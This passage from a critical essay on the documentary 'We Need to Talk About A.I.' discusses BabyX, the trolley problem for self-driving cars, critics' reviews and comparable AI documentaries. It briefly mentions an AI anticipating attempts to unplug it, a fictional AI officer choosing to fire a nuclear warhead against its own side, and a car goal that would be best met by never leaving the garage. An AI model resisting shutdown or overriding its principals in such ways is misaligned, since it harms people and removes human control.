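Sanzel says that consciousness and conscience become central to the documentary, though the film presents consciousness as almost impossible to define. Pooley then asks whether machines could have rights and whether owning a conscious one would be slavery, and she pairs a short passage on sex robots with a clip from *Metropolis* (1927). Consciousness matters to these questions, but much less to whether a machine is dangerous. HAL could be a threat even if it were unconscious and so could not be a victim. A conscious BabyX could be a victim, but it would pose no threat if it had no power over anything.

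BabyX has since become a tool for studying parents. In 2024 psychologists at the University of Auckland sought 80 parents or other caregivers to play games with it, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Digital infant in world-first psychology research* (2024). They wanted to test how changes in a baby's behaviour affect the adult, which they couldn't do with real babies because they can't control how a real baby behaves. *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation* (Bednarski, Henderson and Sagar, 2025) reported that caregivers adjusted to the simulation's cues. Viewers who find BabyX chilling are probably responding to the same cues.

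Soul Machines did less well. It raised more than US$135 million to put digital people into customer service, but some early clients dropped its technology, and cheaper competitors arrived after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Both founders had left by mid-2024 (Keall, *Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out, new investor in*), and several of the company's assistants were by then using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company went into receivership on 5 February 2026 (Hunter, *Soul Machines in receivership*, 2026), owing creditors more than $19.5 million (NBR, *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership*, 2026).

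A failed business doesn't refute the science behind it, and customers may have wanted something cheaper. According to Silverton Consulting, Sagar was still arguing in 2024 that AI needs a body to achieve a true breakthrough. But BabyX was a poor preview of how powerful AI would arrive, because the large advances since the film have come mostly from models that learned from huge quantities of text, without a simulated face or childhood.

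### The self-driving car

The trolley problem is a thought experiment from the 1960s. A runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the track, and someone at a lever can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The University of Edinburgh's *Human after all* (2021) describes a study called Moral Machine, in which MIT researchers replaced the trolley with a self-driving car and varied the ages, sexes, health and even species of the possible victims. Pooley uses the problem to show how hard it is to build ethics into a machine. Steve Omohundro appears in that part of the film.

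The machine would not have to be conscious to make the decision. Sanzel writes that it "would have to be a conscious being", though he may be reporting an interviewee's view rather than drawing his own conclusion. Suppose a car can't stop in time. If it stays in its lane, two pedestrians each have a 20% chance of dying, or 0.4 expected deaths. If it swerves into a wall, its only passenger has a 50% chance of dying, or 0.5 expected deaths. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths stays in its lane. If its programmers decide that a passenger's life counts for half as much as a pedestrian's, the score for swerving falls to 0.25 and the car swerves.

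The car can do this arithmetic without experiencing anything. People make the moral judgement long before the accident, when they choose how much weight to give the passenger. An unconscious machine could still choose, even if weighing deaths properly requires knowing what it is to suffer. A conscious machine would perhaps choose better in cases that no programmer foresaw. Consciousness matters more for blame, since it makes little sense to punish a car that can't mind being punished.

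The trolley problem has obvious faults as a guide to real driving. It assumes that the driver knows exactly who will die and has only two options. In real driving, both are usually uncertain, and it would be better for the car to detect the pedestrians sooner and brake. The problem is also a weak example of losing control of a machine, because the car does exactly what its programmers designed it to do.

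The self-driving car is more useful as a small example of a badly specified goal. A car told only to minimise deaths on its journeys would do best by never leaving the garage. *Outside the Wire* (2021), a Netflix thriller discussed in the University of Edinburgh's article, takes such reasoning much further. A drone pilot defends a strike that killed two soldiers by saying that he saved 38. An AI officer later decides that it is right to fire a nuclear warhead at the United States to stop it from using machines like him in future wars.

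## Reviews, and comparison with other AI documentaries

Only three reviews of *We Need to Talk About A.I.* by critics or specialists seem to exist, and one of those survives only as an extract. Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews, gives the film no critics' score, and there appear to be no awards or published audience figures. Only 45 users of the streaming site Brew rated the film, giving it 3.5 out of 5. On the film database IMDb, a self-described "professional grandfather" wrote in May 2020 that it should be compulsory for teenagers and young adults.

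### What the reviewers thought

Greg Wheeler of The Review Geek gave the film 6.5 out of 10 on 21 May 2020. He liked the interviews best, especially the "lovely back and forth" over whether AI might kill everyone. He found Dullea's narration "almost parodical" and thought it sensationalised the topics. The film brought up *2001* so often, with Dullea in the final shots, that it sometimes felt to him like an advertisement for Kubrick's film. He thought the many news clips that seemed to come from Fox News pushed the film towards fear-mongering, but that reports from other countries partly made up for this. He also wanted more about BabyX and people merging with machines.

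NZ On Screen's page for the film quotes Wheeler's praise but none of his complaints. It also has an extract from the third review, which Catriona Campbell, a Scottish specialist in human-computer interaction, published on her own website on 18 June 2020. Campbell liked the varied material around the interviews, including the news footage, and thought it gave the film a sense of urgency "without going totally doomster on us". The extract may omit complaints, as the one from Wheeler's review does.

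Sanzel called the film "intriguing and occasionally alarmist". He thought Pooley explored the subject from all sides and raised far more questions than she tried to answer, probably on purpose. He found her montage of demagogues unsubtle but recommended the film as a place to start.

### Balanced or sensational?

Wheeler and Sanzel each describe the film as both balanced and alarmist. Both descriptions can be true because they apply to different parts of the film. The interviews are balanced because they include people who disagree. Dullea's narration can still tip the film towards alarm, even if each side gets equal interview time, because he isn't a party to the dispute and no interviewee is there to contradict him.

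Campbell and Wheeler disagree most about the news footage, which she found urgent and he found slanted. They may be describing the same effect, since a rapid series of news clips makes any subject feel urgent, whether or not it is.

Wheeler's objection to the narration is fair, even for someone who shares Russell and Omohundro's worry about AI. Some alarm is appropriate if they are right, but a menacing voice isn't evidence that they are, since it would work just as well in a film about a danger that didn't exist.

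A less obvious weakness of the interviews is that Pooley filmed the experts separately, so the back and forth that Wheeler enjoyed comes from the editing. An expert who seems to be answering an opponent may never have heard what the opponent said. If Booch said that people could always unplug a dangerous machine and Russell said that the machine would have thought of that, whichever of them the film showed second would seem to win the argument.

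### Three films from the same years

Three other documentaries from 2018 to 2020 used the same form as Pooley's, and each shared interviewees with it. The table compares the 22 people besides Dullea on IMDb's cast list for Pooley's film with the lists on the official sites for *Do You Trust This Computer?* and *Machine* (the latter's page is titled *The Experts*). The names for *iHuman* come from two reviews, Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020) and Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)*.

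| Film and director | Interviewees shared with Pooley | Interviewee linked to OpenAI | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Chris Paine | Russell, Tegmark, Michal Kosinski | Elon Musk, a co-founder | Superintelligence, jobs, weapons, misuse of data |
| *iHuman* (2019), Tonje Hessen Schei | Russell, Tegmark, Kosinski, Jürgen Schmidhuber | Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist | Surveillance, corporate power, superintelligence |
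| *Machine* (2020), Justin Krook | Brooks | None | Redundancy, ethics of existing products |

Paine's film is the most similar to Pooley's. In The Film Collaborative's script, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, clips from the *Terminator* films come straight after the title, and HAL soon refuses to open the pod bay doors. Between these clips, Jonathan Nolan, one of the makers of the television series *Westworld*, blames Hollywood for crying wolf about AI so often that people no longer listen. Pooley's interviewees also blame Hollywood, but for giving people too dark a picture of AI. Nolan cites no evidence about what audiences believe, and in Sanzel's account Pooley's interviewees don't either.

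Nobody in Paine's film argues, as Brooks and Etzioni have, that superintelligence is too distant to worry about. Tegmark mentions that view only to reject it. Russell answers it with a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read this the next morning and within months worked out how to make a nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about timing, but experts have also dismissed many things that never happened. Pooley did better by interviewing the doubters themselves, because people usually defend a view better when they hold it.

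Paine covers the merging of people and machines, which Wheeler found missing from Pooley's film. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, argues that people take in a lot of information through their eyes but send out very little, so they need a faster connection to AI. Musk says people must merge with AI "or be left behind". A faster connection would save time, but it wouldn't make the brain think faster, so the person would still slow the partnership down.

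Critics made some of the same complaints about Paine's film as about Pooley's. The Critical Movie Critics' *Movie Review* contrasts its neutral tagline, "Monster or Shangri-La?", with its "melodramatically heavy-handed" style. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) calls it engaging and alarming, but not exactly deep. MaryAnn, in *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, objects that Paine treats two problems as one, machines that surpass people and companies that abuse personal data. Pooley seems to stay closer to the first.

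Paine's film had far more publicity than Pooley's, which had no patron comparable to Elon Musk. Musk paid for Paine's film to stream free for a weekend and tweeted that it had 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018). Some of those views may have lasted only a few seconds. Rotten Tomatoes' *Do You Trust This Computer?* page lists 13 reviews of Paine's film, 69% of them favourable.

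*iHuman* is bleaker than Pooley's film. The reviewer for One Room With A View (2020) thought it was as much a horror film as a documentary, with a threatening score and a digital monster representing AI. Much of it concerns Facebook, Google and state surveillance, so Schei could film people already affected by the technology it covers, which Pooley mostly couldn't. Rotten Tomatoes lists only five critics' reviews of *iHuman* and gives no critics' score. One is by Cath Clarke of the Guardian, who gave the film 3 out of 5 and praised the range and calibre of its interviews.

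*iHuman* also shows that interviewing experts who appear in other AI documentaries risks repetition. Kosinski told both Schei and Paine that one day of humanity's data, printed on paper, would make a stack reaching the sun four times over. Pooley also interviewed Kosinski, but she included people from outside this group, such as the philosophers David Chalmers and Andy Clark.

Krook made the most reassuring of the three films. According to RNZ's *Machine* (2020), he tries to persuade viewers that robots are unlikely to hunt them down soon, and treats being made redundant as the more common fear. SBS's *'Machine' examines Artificial Intelligence and asks, 'Are we screwed?'* reports that he spent a year talking to experts and still expected calamities if people ignored the ethics of AI. His cast includes a maker of sex robots, the founder of a company that makes chatbot friends, two Audi executives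 and Iyad Rahwan, who co-created the Moral Machine study of self-driving cars. They could talk about their own products or experiments. Pooley used the same kinds of examples, but mainly to raise questions about machines nobody had built, so viewers had less to check the experts' claims against. RNZ reviewed *Machine* but apparently not her film.

### The heads of the AI companies

Pooley's listed cast includes no head of a leading AI company. The business people in it ran smaller companies, such as Louis Rosenberg's Unanimous A.I. and Sagar's Soul Machines. It isn't publicly known whether she asked anyone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind for an interview. Such interviews were possible at the time, since Paine interviewed Musk, and Schei interviewed Sutskever.

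The omission matters because Pooley's interviewees accuse companies of being driven by greed, and nobody from the most important ones replies. Someone from those companies might also have given warnings, which are harder to dismiss when they come from people building the technology. In *iHuman*, Sutskever says OpenAI is trying to give machines goals that match people's, but he also says that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships" and that people will no longer be economically useful for nearly any task.

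Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell did get interviews with the heads of AI companies for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026). In the film, Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts whether it is wise to have a child. According to Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, he interviewed more than 40 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

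Critics disagreed about whether the company heads' appearances helped the film. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) faults the directors for giving company heads, who have an enormous financial interest, as much credence as their critics, and describes the heads as promising that everything will be great. But when Altman was asked to reassure Roher that all would be well, he replied that this was "impossible", according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*. The critic for Screen Daily (2026) thought the film got stronger when the company heads appeared, but complained that Roher accepted whatever people told him.

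By leaving the companies out, Pooley avoided giving them a platform, but she also lost the chance to press the people who would make the decisions. She should have dealt with their conflict of interest by interviewing them and asking harder questions.

### Later films and the limits of balance

Roher and Tyrell's film is the closest successor to Pooley's, because it also sets alarm against hope and leaves viewers to decide. TheWrap's reviewer called the result unproductive, and Screen Daily's called it "toothless". But only about six of the 53 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were unfavourable, giving the film a score of 89%.

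Their criticism could apply to Pooley's film too, though part of it seems to apply less. Roher and Tyrell's film moves from despair to hope, and TheWrap's reviewer objected that each side speaks at length unchallenged. Pooley cuts quickly between opposing opinions, so viewers don't have to wait half an hour for a reply. She still gives no verdict, which is reasonable when informed people disagree as much as her interviewees do, provided she shows where each argument is weak. The surviving reviews don't show how often she did.

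*The AI Doc* also dated almost at once. One of its speakers predicts that any examples in it will seem clumsy by its release, and Nonfics' *'The AI Doc' Review* agrees. Even Book and Film Globe's favourable review, *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*, calls it a "damned-for-obsolescence time capsule". Paine's film had a similar problem with Musk's 2018 warning that "we have five years". Pooley's heavy use of HAL irritated Wheeler, but it is an advantage in this respect, because new products can't make a fictional computer from 1968 out of date.

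Several of these films share a form as well as the conclusion in Pooley's title, that we need to talk about AI. A speaker in *iHuman* calls AI "the most important conversation of our time", and NZ On Screen says some call it the most important "in human history". *The AI Doc* ends by urging people to talk about AI, according to RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. The conclusion is safe because people who otherwise disagree can accept it, but it gives them little idea of what to decide.

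Valerie Veatch takes a side in *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), tracing links between AI and eugenics and treating the promise of superintelligence as pseudoscience. She paid for most of the film herself and built it from nearly forty Zoom interviews. She told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, that it is a lie that a computer can think and will replace humanity.

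The history doesn't establish Veatch's claim. Racists may have shaped the early measurement of intelligence, but nobody can infer from that what a machine will be able to do, and the claim is hard to reconcile with a model that plans AI experiments more efficiently than specialists. Her film is more useful for including people such as the Kenyan workers who prepare data for AI systems. The best-known doubters in Pooley's cast mostly dispute how soon superintelligence will come and whether people could control it. Veatch asks who profits from the talk about it and who does the work. The reviews of Pooley's film don't mention such workers.

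Pooley's cast is also narrow in gender, with 20 men and two women, the legal scholar Karen Yeung and the engineer Mary Cummings. In *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*, anlen and Cizek (2026) list warning signs that include a cast made up almost entirely of men whom the director introduces as AI experts, and an ending on the question "What makes us human?" Pooley's last line, "What do we want the role of humans to be?", comes close to that question but is a better one. Unlike a definition of humanity, an answer to it would tell us which jobs or decisions to keep from machines.
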